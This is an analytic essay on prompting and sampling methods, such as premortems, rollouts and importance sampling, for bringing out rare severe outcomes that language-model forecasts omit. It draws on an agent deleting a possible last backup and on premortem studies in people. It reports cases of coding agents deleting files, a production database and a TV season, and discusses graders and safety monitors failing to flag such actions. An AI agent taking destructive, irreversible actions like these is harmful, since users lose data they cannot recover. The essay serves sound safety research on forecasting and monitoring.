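# Prompting and sampling strategies for surfacing unlikely severe consequences

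## Why forecasts miss rare disasters, and four ways to look for them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take a description of a situation and a proposed action and predict what will follow. People use these predictions, called consequence forecasts, to vet plans, and developers use them to train and supervise AI agents, which are language models that run commands and operate software for a user. The forecasts tend to describe the ordinary course of events and often omit tail outcomes, which are both unlikely and severe. Researchers have tried several ways of questioning and sampling models to bring out these outcomes.

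Suppose an agent's job has stopped because a server's disk is full. The agent finds a 400-gigabyte directory called "export_old", in which no file has changed for fourteen months, and proposes to delete it. A plain forecast might be that the command will free 400 gigabytes, the job can restart, and no running program appears to use these files. All of that is probably true, but it omits the possibility that the directory holds the only backup of the company's older customer records, because somebody removed the originals during a migration. The agent cannot rule this out from the name or the dates, since junk and archives both consist of old files that nobody touches.

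Losses like this do happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the 207 that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% involved deletion. Where a report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable, and 23% were total losses, for example of personal data without backups. The sample consists of complaints, so it can't be used to estimate how many deletions go well. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show whose backup system had failed, and the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

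A forecast that omits a rare disaster will usually be right. If one such directory in 200 holds a last copy (an invented figure), a forecast that never mentions the possibility is right 199 times in 200. Training data may also make models less likely to predict failures. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of video models that predict the results of a robot's movements, includes a case where the robot failed to lift a milk carton but the model generated a clean, successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to the model having seen mostly successes in training. This is a single case from video, so it is only suggestive for text.

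Deletion can also change a system's state without producing informative output, an example given in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026). A model that correctly predicts the next screen may therefore predict an empty line.

Models find it even harder to predict effects on things that the command does not name. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting how software, games and other environments would respond to an action, then compared the predictions with what happened when the action was run. Average success was 43.5% when the action changed nothing and 5.1% when it also changed something it did not name. The unnamed changes may not explain the whole gap, because nearly all the tasks that included them were also long audits that depended on events many turns back. Backups are one thing a command can destroy without naming. Tom's Hardware reported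 that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that serves car rental firms, and the cloud provider's system wiped the backups along with it.

### When a forecast becomes a grade

Omitting rare disasters does the most harm when someone grades actions by their predicted consequences. Let $g$ be the benefit of the deletion, $L$ the loss if the directory held the last copy, and $p$ the probability that it did. The expected value of deleting is $(1-p)g - pL$, but a grader who reads only the typical forecast, which leaves out the loss, scores the deletion at $g$. Suppose the deletion saves one hour of work, losing the records would add 5,000 hours, and $p$ is 1 in 200. The expected value is then about −24 hours, but the grader scores it at +1 hour.

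*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on grades of this kind. It addresses a fault in ordinary training on human feedback, where a rater judges an answer immediately and has to guess how things will turn out. Liang and colleagues call this guess the foresight value, the utility a person expects given beliefs that the AI's own answer may have distorted. In their method, a language model simulates what happens once the user acts on the advice, and the rater sees that outcome before grading. In a study with 200 participants and a simulated shop, people regretted their decisions at a rate of 0.64 with the ordinarily trained chatbot and 0.23 with the one trained on simulated hindsight. Before they learned the outcome, their satisfaction with the two chatbots was almost the same.

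Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulating model do not give the chatbot a reason to deceive, because the errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the user. That seems right about deception, but it does not protect against omissions. If the simulation always leaves out the lost backup, the rater sees only the freed disk space and rewards the deletion. The shopping experiments could not have revealed this problem because the outcome they simulated was whether a product met the buyer's stated requirement, such as 8K resolution.

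Other methods don't use a rater. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model predicts what the agent would observe after each candidate action, and a second network estimates the chance of success from there. The agent's training uses that estimate. In theory, an action's value is an average over every state that could follow it. The method instead scores a single predicted observation, which the model writes by choosing the most likely continuation at each step, so a 1-in-200 loss cannot affect the score, however large it is.

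The shortcut works well where no catastrophe is possible. It helped raise success from 63.5% to 87.5% on a set of text-based household tasks in which the worst result is an unfinished task. But Gao and colleagues found that predictions exactly matched only 26% of the observations that revealed objects new to the agent, compared with 99.7% of those that followed from what it had already seen. Predicting the contents of an unopened directory is like predicting those new objects.

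Training can make this worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A deletion is such an action if the forecast leaves out a disaster it could cause. The same weakness affects predictive guardrails, which forecast an agent's next action and warn about it or block it before the agent carries it out. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) states explicitly that simulating an action to screen it helps only as far as the model can predict indirect consequences.

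### Four ways to look for the lost backup

One approach is to ask about failure directly. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described an exercise in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains what went wrong, instead of discussing what might go wrong as in an ordinary critique. A premortem prompt applies this to a model: "It is a month later, and deleting this directory has turned out to be a serious mistake. Explain what happened." Failure enumeration keeps the ordinary form: "List ten ways deleting this directory could go wrong." Either may bring up the lost backup. But the premortem prompt presupposes a disaster, so it will also tend to produce one for a directory full of junk.

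A worst-case prompt is a request for a single answer: "What is the most severe outcome that could plausibly follow from deleting this directory?" The answer depends on how strictly the model interprets "plausibly", and may range from a lost afternoon of work to the collapse of the company.

The remaining methods keep the question neutral and change how outcomes are sampled. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as one that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a text description of the resulting state. A language model that writes out how events unfold in this way is a simulator, and each course of events sampled from it is a rollout. For the directory, the simulator writes out the month after the deletion 1,000 times from the same starting point, and a judge, either a person or another model, marks every rollout in which records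 are permanently lost. The judge's errors add to the simulator's.

If the loss almost never turns up, one can steer the simulator towards it. Importance sampling draws rollouts from an altered simulator, called the proposal distribution, in which old directories often hold the last copy. It then corrects for the alteration by weighting each rollout by its probability under the original simulator divided by its probability under the altered one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method to harmful answers by steering a model's internal activations to make harmful output more common, sampling from this unsafe version, and reweighting the samples to the original model. Adversarial search uses no weights. It varies the details of the server, the company and the later events until a rollout ends in permanent loss, but it doesn't estimate how likely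 that rollout was.

Any of these methods could catch every real danger by flagging every deletion, so a comparison has to count both missed dangers and false alarms. Recall is the share of real dangers that a method flags. Precision is the share of its warnings that point to real dangers, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, five of which would destroy a last copy, and a method flags four of those five along with 50 of the 995 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, but its precision is only about 7% because 50 of its 54 warnings are about harmless deletions.

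A warning about a 1-in-200 risk is not wrong just because nothing bad happened, so researchers need another way to decide which dangers were real. In the directory example, someone can open the directory and look for other copies. Forecasts about people or markets can rarely be checked this way, so a study's recall figure for them is only as good as the list of dangers the researchers chose to count.

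### Finding a disaster and estimating its probability

Engineers who test cars, aircraft and other software-controlled machines in simulation separate finding failures from estimating their probability. Discussions of language models often merge the two. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) distinguishes finding any disturbance that makes a system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability that a failure will occur. Searching for any failure uncovers unknown failure modes, while acceptance and certification call for the probability estimate.

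For the agent with the full disk, it may be enough to find the possible disaster without estimating its probability. An operator who sees a single rollout in which the customer records vanish knows what to check, and if the check takes a minute, the exact odds hardly matter. The odds matter when checking takes a lot of work or when one person has hundreds of warnings to review. A premortem prompt, a failure list, a worst-case prompt and adversarial search can all find the lost backup, but its appearance in their output is no evidence of how common it is. Plain rollouts and importance sampling can support an estimate, but they need many more samples.

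An estimate of how often severe behaviour occurs also needs a stated distribution of prompts, because changing the distribution changes the answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) separates estimating this frequency under an explicit distribution from isolated elicitation, in which a tester gets a model to misbehave at least once. The paper claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities in which it could compare its estimates with direct sampling. That restriction is sensible, but it excludes the rarest events.

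### Three probabilities of the same loss

"How likely is it that deleting this directory destroys the last copy?" can refer to three numbers, which need not agree. The first is how often it happens in the world, meaning the share of directories that hold a last copy among all those that would look like this one to the agent. The second is the share of the simulator's rollouts that end in the loss. The third is the percentage the model states when asked.

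In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) compared a simulator with the real world unusually directly. They had a model manage two human workers in Cairo who were buying parts for desk lamps, then built a simulated version of the job. They report that language models tend to simulate a world with too few difficulties. At first, for example, a lamp design that nobody had tested worked every time. When they let the simulator decide what mistakes the workers made, it produced nine, all late reports or detours of a few minutes. Ahmed and Khalil therefore had a separate program draw mistakes at random, at roughly the rates they had counted among the real workers, and had the simulator play them out. This fix requires knowing how often each mistake really happens. Ahmed and Khalil had counted wrong turns, but few people have counted how often backups are lost.

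Importance sampling does not correct for this gap, because its weights recover the simulator's own probability. If the records are lost once in a million simulated rollouts but once in 200 real cases, even a flawless estimate will be one in a million.

How often an outcome appears in a model's simulations can also differ from the probability the same model gives for it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to pick among five options with probabilities of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%. It chose the first option in all 200 separate calls, though the 5% option should have come up about ten times. When asked to describe such distributions in a single answer, the model came close to the targets.

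The prompt had supplied those targets, so the model may have done little more than copy them when describing them. Better evidence comes from a test on 100 opinion-survey questions, in which Jang and colleagues measured the distance from real survey results on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The distance was 0.22 when the model was asked to describe the spread of answers, and 0.46 when the answers of many simulated respondents were pooled. A model might therefore put the risk to the backup at 2% and never write a rollout in which it occurs. The collapse may be milder in long rollouts, because they have more places to diverge than one-word choices do.

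The probabilities that models state can also be inconsistent. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. The score is the stated chance of success minus the chance of success implied by the failure answer, so answers of 70% and 40% give 70 − 60 = +10. Fourteen models scored above zero, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism, and two scored below.

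The label is doubtful because the score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so a model can raise it by exaggerating the chance of either failure or success. The result does show that the paired answers are inconsistent, by an average of 4 to 17 points depending on the model. The scenarios had reasonable probabilities between 20% and 80%, far above 1 in 200, where an error of even four points would be eight times the probability itself.

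## What probability theory says about samples, rare events and false alarms

Counting disasters in sampled rollouts lets us estimate their probability without asking a model for a percentage. But finding a rare disaster can take many rollouts, and each one is another chance for the judge to flag a disaster that did not occur.

### The chance of at least one hit

Let $p$ be the probability that one rollout contains the disaster. A rollout misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent rollouts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

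$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ of losing the backup in a simulated rollout matches the assumed real-world risk of 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The loss has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 100 rollouts and a 95% chance in 600. It takes $1/p$ = 200 rollouts on average to see the first loss. A 95% chance of seeing one takes about $3/p$ rollouts, because the probability of seeing none in $n$ rollouts is $(1-p)^n$, which is roughly $e^{-pn}$, and $e^{-3}$ is about 5%.

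By the same arithmetic, 100 clean rollouts only rule out risks above roughly 3%, because at a 3% risk all 100 would still come out clean about 5% of the time. The deletion saves one hour but could lose 5,000, so it isn't worth doing if the risk is above about 1 in 5,000. Ruling out risks above that level takes about 15,000 clean rollouts.

If the simulator produces the loss in only 0.05% of rollouts, a tenth of the true rate, the chance of seeing it at least once falls to 5% with 100 rollouts and 26% with 600. Raising that chance back to 95% takes about 6,000 rollouts, and the user couldn't tell from the first 600 that more were needed.

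The formula is also too optimistic when $p$ is an average over actions with different risks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows this with repeated attempts at mathematics problems. One small model had an average success rate of 27% per attempt, which would give a 96% chance of at least one success in ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Dangerous actions could vary in the same way. If the simulator shows the disaster in 1% of rollouts for half of them and never for the other half, the average is still 0.5%, but 600 rollouts catch only half of the dangers.

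### How false alarms add up

Suppose a single report of a disaster is enough to flag an action, and the judge wrongly reports one in 0.1% of the rollouts of a harmless action, such as deleting a temporary file that the agent just created. The chance of at least one false report in $n$ rollouts is $1-(1-0.001)^n$, so the false-alarm rate is 9.5% at 100 rollouts and 45% at 600.

Radar engineers face the same problem when they combine many weak signals into one detection. In *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR*, a paper on spotting ships from satellites, Kononov (2025) notes that raising a flag when any one of ten signals is positive increases the detection rate from 37% for a single signal to 99%. This rule also multiplies a small false-alarm rate by about ten.

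How many of the warnings are real depends on how common dangerous actions are. Let $b$ be the share of actions that are dangerous, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{bR}{bR+(1-b)F}.$$

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning it carries the 0.5% risk of disaster, and the judge recognises every real disaster. For simplicity, this example ignores the judge's mistaken reports on dangerous actions. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous. With 100 rollouts per action, the method flags 39 of those and about 9,500 harmless ones, a precision of about 0.4%. With 600 rollouts, it flags 95 dangerous actions and about 45,000 harmless ones, and precision falls to 0.2%. Under this rule, more rollouts always lower precision, from 0.5% with a single rollout towards 0.1%, the share of dangerous actions, as the method gets closer to flagging every action.

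Equivalently, the odds that a warning is real equal the odds before the warning, here 1 to 999, multiplied by $R/F$. For half of the warnings to be real, $R/F$ must reach 999, so even a method that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

Real checkers also have low precision when the problem they look for is rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models that look for fabricated citations, calculated that if 2% of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 warnings from GPT-5.1 would be false. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer fabrications but had more than double the precision, because it raised far fewer false alarms. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for misbehaving agents, a language-model judge had a precision of 60% on data in which 8.1% of the cases were bad. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be 1.7% if one case in 1,000 were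 bad.

Warnings with a precision of 0.2% can still be worth checking if each check is quick. At 600 rollouts, there are about 475 warnings for each dangerous action caught, so checking them at one minute each takes about eight hours. Catching the action saves 25 hours on average, since it had a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of 5,000 hours. At ten minutes per warning, the checks would take about 79 hours, which is more than they save.

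The same trade-off limits how many rollouts are worth running, even if they are free. The early rollouts find most of the disasters that sampling will find, while later ones keep producing false alarms. With these numbers, the best choice is about 500 rollouts if a check takes one minute and about 100 if it takes five. If a check takes more than about seven and a half minutes, it is better not to sample at all. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in code generation, where a model keeps trying until a program passes its tests. When a faulty program that passed the tests did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with computing costs set to zero.

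### Requiring several reports, or checking each one

One remedy is to flag an action only if at least $k$ of its $n$ rollouts produce a report. If each rollout produces one independently with probability $r$, the chance of a flag is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}r^j(1-r)^{n-j},$$

with $r$ = 0.5% for a dangerous action and 0.1% for a harmless one. At 600 rollouts, with one dangerous action in 1,000, this gives:

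| Reports needed | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 45% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 58% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 35% | 0.33% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 18% | 0.04% | 32% |

Kononov picks the smallest threshold of at least two that brings the overall false-alarm rate below the rate for a single signal. Here that threshold is five reports, which gives a recall of only 18%. More rollouts ease the conflict between recall and false alarms, because dangerous and harmless actions then produce clearly different numbers of reports. With 6,000 rollouts, a dangerous action yields about 30 reports and a harmless one about six, so a threshold of 16 gives a recall above 99% and a precision of about two-thirds. But if the simulator gives the disaster a tenth of its true probability, real reports become rarer than the judge's mistakes, and telling dangerous actions from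 harmless ones takes far more than 6,000 rollouts.

These figures assume that the judge's errors are spread randomly across harmless actions. They may cluster, for example if the judge misreads every rollout that mentions a "purge" of old logs. Suppose it errs in 5% of the rollouts for one harmless action in 50 and never errs on the others. Its average error rate is still 0.1%. With 600 rollouts per action, it flags nearly all the actions it misreads, whether the threshold is one report or four, so the false-alarm rate stays at 2%. Raising the threshold from one to four then misses more real dangers while removing almost no false alarms, so precision drops from 4.5% to 1.7%.

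The alternative is to keep the threshold at one report and pass each report to a second check. Suppose the check confirms 90% of the real reports and 5% of the mistaken ones. At 600 rollouts, recall is 93%, the false-alarm rate is 3% and precision is about 3%. Precision is slightly better than with a three-report threshold, and recall is far higher. But this improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If it confirms half of the mistaken reports instead of 5%, the false-alarm rate rises to 26% and precision falls below 0.4%.

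Asking the same model again is unlikely to give that independence. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers, each model's ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Using different models helps more, but less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item in total.

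According to Iyengar, in the limit of many samples, taking a majority of $k$ verdicts lowers precision exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, moving from one verdict to nine multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for right ones, so the extra verdicts did not help. On a graduate-level science test, the factors were 0.75 and 1.07, and the extra verdicts helped. The results differed because the wrong mathematics answers were harder to detect, with a third of them accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

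For the directory, the best second check is probably to search the backup system for other copies. The search can expose a false alarm whether the first judge misread the rollout or the simulator invented a last copy in a directory full of junk. A second reading of the rollout can catch only the judge's mistake.

A developer can also set the alarm threshold from labelled examples instead of assuming error rates. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* for a monitor that scores a model's output step by step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. One of their methods keeps the false-alarm rate under a chosen level on average, after adding a margin of roughly $1/(m+1)$ for $m$ harmless examples. A guarantee of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 harmless examples, even if none of them sets off the alarm. They can cap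 the rate of missed dangers in the same way, but this causes more false alarms and requires labelled examples of dangerous outputs. Both guarantees require examples drawn from the same mix of cases the monitor will be used on, and such examples are hard to get for disasters that have rarely happened.

### Importance sampling

Plain sampling is also a poor way to measure a small risk. If the true risk is 0.5% per rollout, 100 rollouts will contain no disaster 61% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. The next possible estimate is 1%, twice the true risk. Importance sampling can give a usable estimate from far fewer draws than plain sampling.

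Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original simulator writes rollout $x$, $Q(x)$ its probability under the proposal distribution, and $A$ the set of rollouts that contain the disaster. Draw $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from $Q$ and compute

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i\in A]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the rollout contains the disaster and 0 otherwise. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because $Q$ cancels when one takes the expected value of a single draw:

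$$\sum_{x\in A}Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\sum_{x\in A}P(x)=p.$$

The cancellation works only if the proposal can produce every disaster that the original simulator can, as *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) states. Any disaster with $Q(x)=0$ drops out of the sum, which makes the estimate too low.

The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{x\in A}\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-p^2\right).$$

Setting $Q=P$ gives plain sampling, with variance $p(1-p)/n$. Its relative error, the standard deviation divided by $p$, is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$, which is 141% for $p$ = 0.5% and 100 draws. Suppose instead that a proposal produces the disaster in 20% of its draws, and that every disastrous rollout has the same weight, 0.005/0.2 = 0.025. A set of 100 draws then typically contains 20 ± 4 disasters, so the estimate is 0.5% ± 0.1 percentage points, a relative error of 20%. Plain sampling would need about 5,000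 rollouts to match that.

*An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* (Biondini, 2015) shows that importance sampling can in theory eliminate the error entirely. If the proposal distribution draws only disasters, in proportion to their original probabilities, every draw has weight $p$, the probability of disaster, so the estimate is exact. But building that proposal requires already knowing $p$.

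Unequal weights can make the method unreliable. Suppose the records can be lost in two ways: a forgotten migration, with probability 0.4%, and a silent fault in the backup software, with probability 0.1%. A proposal might produce the forgotten migration in 19.99% of draws and the software fault in only 0.01%. It still produces a disaster in 20% of draws, but its relative error at 100 draws is about 200%, worse than plain sampling. In 99 runs out of 100, the software fault never appears and the estimate settles near 0.4%, which looks precise. In the remaining run, the fault appears with a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate above 10%. The average over many runs is the correct 0.5%, but hardly any single run gives that figure. A lecture at the CRISM Summer School (2018), a statistics course, warns against proposals that give some outcomes a probability close to zero for this reason.

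Long texts make equal weights unlikely. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so small changes to each word's probability compound. Biondini illustrates this with coin tosses. The chance of at least 85 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 2.4 in ten trillion. A coin biased to land heads 70% of the time makes such runs much more common. Each head then has a weight of 0.5/0.7 and each tail 0.5/0.3, and multiplying these gives a run with exactly 85 heads a weight of about 8 ten-billionths. Building a workable proposal for a language model is a separate problem, discussed later with the experiments that tried it.

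The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate. In the equal-weights example, an ordinary rollout has a weight of about 1.24, so if the judge mislabels just one as a disaster, an estimate that should be 0.5% rises by 1.24 percentage points. On average, a 0.1% error rate adds about 0.1 points, just as in plain sampling. If the real risk is one in a million, most of the estimate will come from the judge's errors.

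Someone who only wants to see the disaster can ignore the weights. Cohen (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, notes that the expected number of draws needed to get the first hit is one divided by the proposal's probability of the event. The proposal that shows the disaster 20% of the time therefore needs five draws on average instead of 200. Many proposals can reach a rare event quickly, so Cohen suggests preferring those whose typical hits are least surprising under the original model. In the directory example, this would favour a forgotten migration over a meteorite hitting the data centre.

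### The limit set by the simulator

Reweighting recovers only the simulator's own probability. If the simulator cannot produce an outcome, $p$ is zero and $1-(1-p)^n$ is zero for every $n$. An altered simulator might still write the outcome, and a reader might take it seriously, but its weight is $0/Q(x)$ and the estimate stays at zero. Language models normally give every next word some probability, so exact zeros are more likely to come from the way people sample. One common setting keeps only the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability at each step, so a disaster that depends on a dropped word will never appear.

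A simulator that merely gets the risk wrong is harder to notice. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyse a similar problem with scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. An estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. With $X$ for the catastrophe and $S$ for a sound argument,

$$P(X)=P(X\mid S)\,P(S)+P(X\mid \neg S)\,P(\neg S).$$

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

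In the directory example, suppose importance sampling shows convincingly that the records are lost in one in a million simulated rollouts. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the simulator is wrong about how companies keep backups, in which case the risk is 1 in 200. The overall risk is then about 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the simulator is wrong, and another million rollouts would not change that.

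Ord and colleagues say that doubt about the reasoning behind an extremely low risk estimate should raise the overall estimate, because almost any other value is higher. This applies to a simulator's estimate even though a flawed simulator could also overstate the risk. The paper adds that a second, independent argument reduces this doubt. For a simulator, that argument could come from records of how often old directories held the last copy. A second language model would add less if it learned about backups from much the same text.

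## Experiments with people: premortems, fault trees and imagined failure

Psychologists studied how people imagine failure and use lists of dangers long before anyone tried these methods on chatbots. People give more reasons for a failure when they assume it has happened, and they barely notice when a list of dangers has gaps. Naming or imagining an event also makes it seem more likely, whatever its real probability. Few of these experiments checked whether the dangers people listed were real.

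### Where the 30% figure comes from

Advocates of the premortem often say it makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems. The figure comes from the 2007 article in which Klein described the exercise. He wrote that people become 30% better at "correctly" finding the reasons for an outcome if they imagine it has already happened, and credited the finding to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

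That study, *Back to the Future*, asked people to explain events, and separately varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. Certainty had a large effect, while past or future made little difference. When an event was certain, people gave longer explanations, and more of their reasons were episodic, meaning they described particular happenings. For the old directory in the earlier example, "an engineer removed the originals during the March migration" is an episodic reason, while "the company documents its backups badly" is not. A second experiment suggested that certainty changed the type of explanation people chose rather than how long they spent on it.

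*The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, reports that certainty increased the number of reasons people gave by about 30%, and that Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of those reasons. Klein's word "correctly" so has no basis in the study. Mitchell and colleagues were more cautious, writing that looking back on a future event "might improve decision-making" (quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *The merits of thinking the unthinkable*, 2012).

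The difference matters because extra reasons may or may not identify real dangers. Suppose a deletion carries four real dangers. When asked what might go wrong, a team lists ten reasons, two of which are real dangers. When asked to assume the deletion has failed, the team adds three more, which raises the number of reasons by 30% whether or not any of the three are real. If one is real, recall rises from 50% to 75% and precision from 20% to 23%. If none is, recall stays at 50% and precision falls to 15%.

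The 1989 result also suggests which part of a premortem prompt matters most. "It is a month later" places the deletion in the past, and "deleting this directory has turned out to be a serious mistake" makes the failure certain. If models respond as people do, the second part produces the extra reasons. It also encourages models to invent disasters, so it may cause both the gain in recall and the false alarms.

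*Prototypical prospection* (2012) may explain why the past setting did so little. It argues that people tend to picture a future event as a typical example of its kind, partly because real history does not constrain what they picture, as it does for past events. The past in a premortem is invented, so real history does not constrain it either.

### Premortems lower confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) ran the best-known test of the full premortem exercise, asking 178 university students to evaluate a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Dickinson's *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (2018), one group did a premortem, and the others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or served as a control. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered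 most in the premortem group.

The cons-only group is the most useful comparison, because listing cons is close to failure enumeration. Both groups looked for weaknesses, but only the premortem group assumed that the plan had failed. The result therefore fits the idea that the premortem's effect comes from treating failure as certain. But lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than the students had thought, and confidence ratings don't measure the plan's quality.

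In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) compared imagined failure with imagined success. They showed 53 students a university's plan for handling a security breach, which gave people five days to change their email passwords. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had completely failed, lost more confidence than those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task (the control group). Only the premortem group differed from the control group. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the technique led to "better idea generation", but they report only ratings of confidence and understanding, which don't measure ideas.

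Even when a premortem makes people less confident, they may not act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people in total, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. They also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as weather or bad luck. People who did a premortem were no more likely to try to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction.

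Gandhi and colleagues interpret the shift in blame as self-serving. That is plausible for health goals, but someone predicting a basketball play-off has almost no control over the result, so bad luck may be the right explanation. Either way, a list of uncontrollable causes contains little that a reader can check.

Coming up with better reasons for failure does not guarantee that teams will act on them either. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, that did premortems early in year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

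### Finding rare risks in a real project

In *How to catch a black swan*, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring recall. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, trained 51 in the premortem and 50 in brainstorming, and put them in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. The scenario came from a real project that had suffered "black swans", hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic problems that its planners had missed.

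A panel of senior faculty members scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. They also checked which risks matched the project's actual black swans. The premortem teams found more of the black swans and more "quality" risks, meaning those that scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

This is the best evidence that premortems help people find rare, severe dangers, because the panel could compare the lists with what happened in a real project. But it covers only one project, and because people worked in teams, the comparison rests on between 17 and 25 teams rather than 101 independent results. The project's history is also an incomplete record of the dangers, because it leaves out any that the project escaped by luck. The quality score doesn't measure precision, since a false alarm can be both creative and plausible.

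The premortem's advantage may come from inviting criticism rather than from assuming failure, since brainstorming, as usually taught, tells people to hold criticism back. In his dissertation, also called *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop credits the premortem with making it safe for team members to criticise each other and question assumptions. A fairer comparison would have both groups criticise the plan but only one assume that it had failed.

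Auditors face a similar problem when they look for fraud, which is rare and costly. In *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions on Auditors' Generation of Material Frauds*, Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) tested 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. According to Dickinson, the premortem produced more and better fraud risks than brainstorming did.

The premortem studies should also measure whether the exercise improves people's judgment of risk and the quality of their ideas, as an experiment on ordinary brainstorming did. *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* compared the fraud risk ratings that auditors gave alone with those their teams gave after a discussion. The ratings rose, especially when fraud was present. If they had risen as much for honest companies, the discussion would have made the auditors more suspicious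 without making them better at spotting fraud. The teams also ended up with fewer ideas but more good ones, so the discussions would have looked like a failure if judged by a simple count of ideas, like the one behind the 30% figure.

Honest cases are particularly important for testing premortems, because people can find reasons for failure in any plan. A reason should count as a warning only if it fits this plan better than others. An investor in start-ups told Journal of Accountancy that premortems had made his team consider risks it would normally miss, but that certain causes kept coming up, such as the chief executive dying unexpectedly or the company running out of cash. Those risks are real, but they apply to almost every start-up, so they do little to separate the dangerous investments from the rest. The warning "Someone may still need these files" has the same weakness, because it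 applies to almost any deletion.

### Gaps that people do not notice

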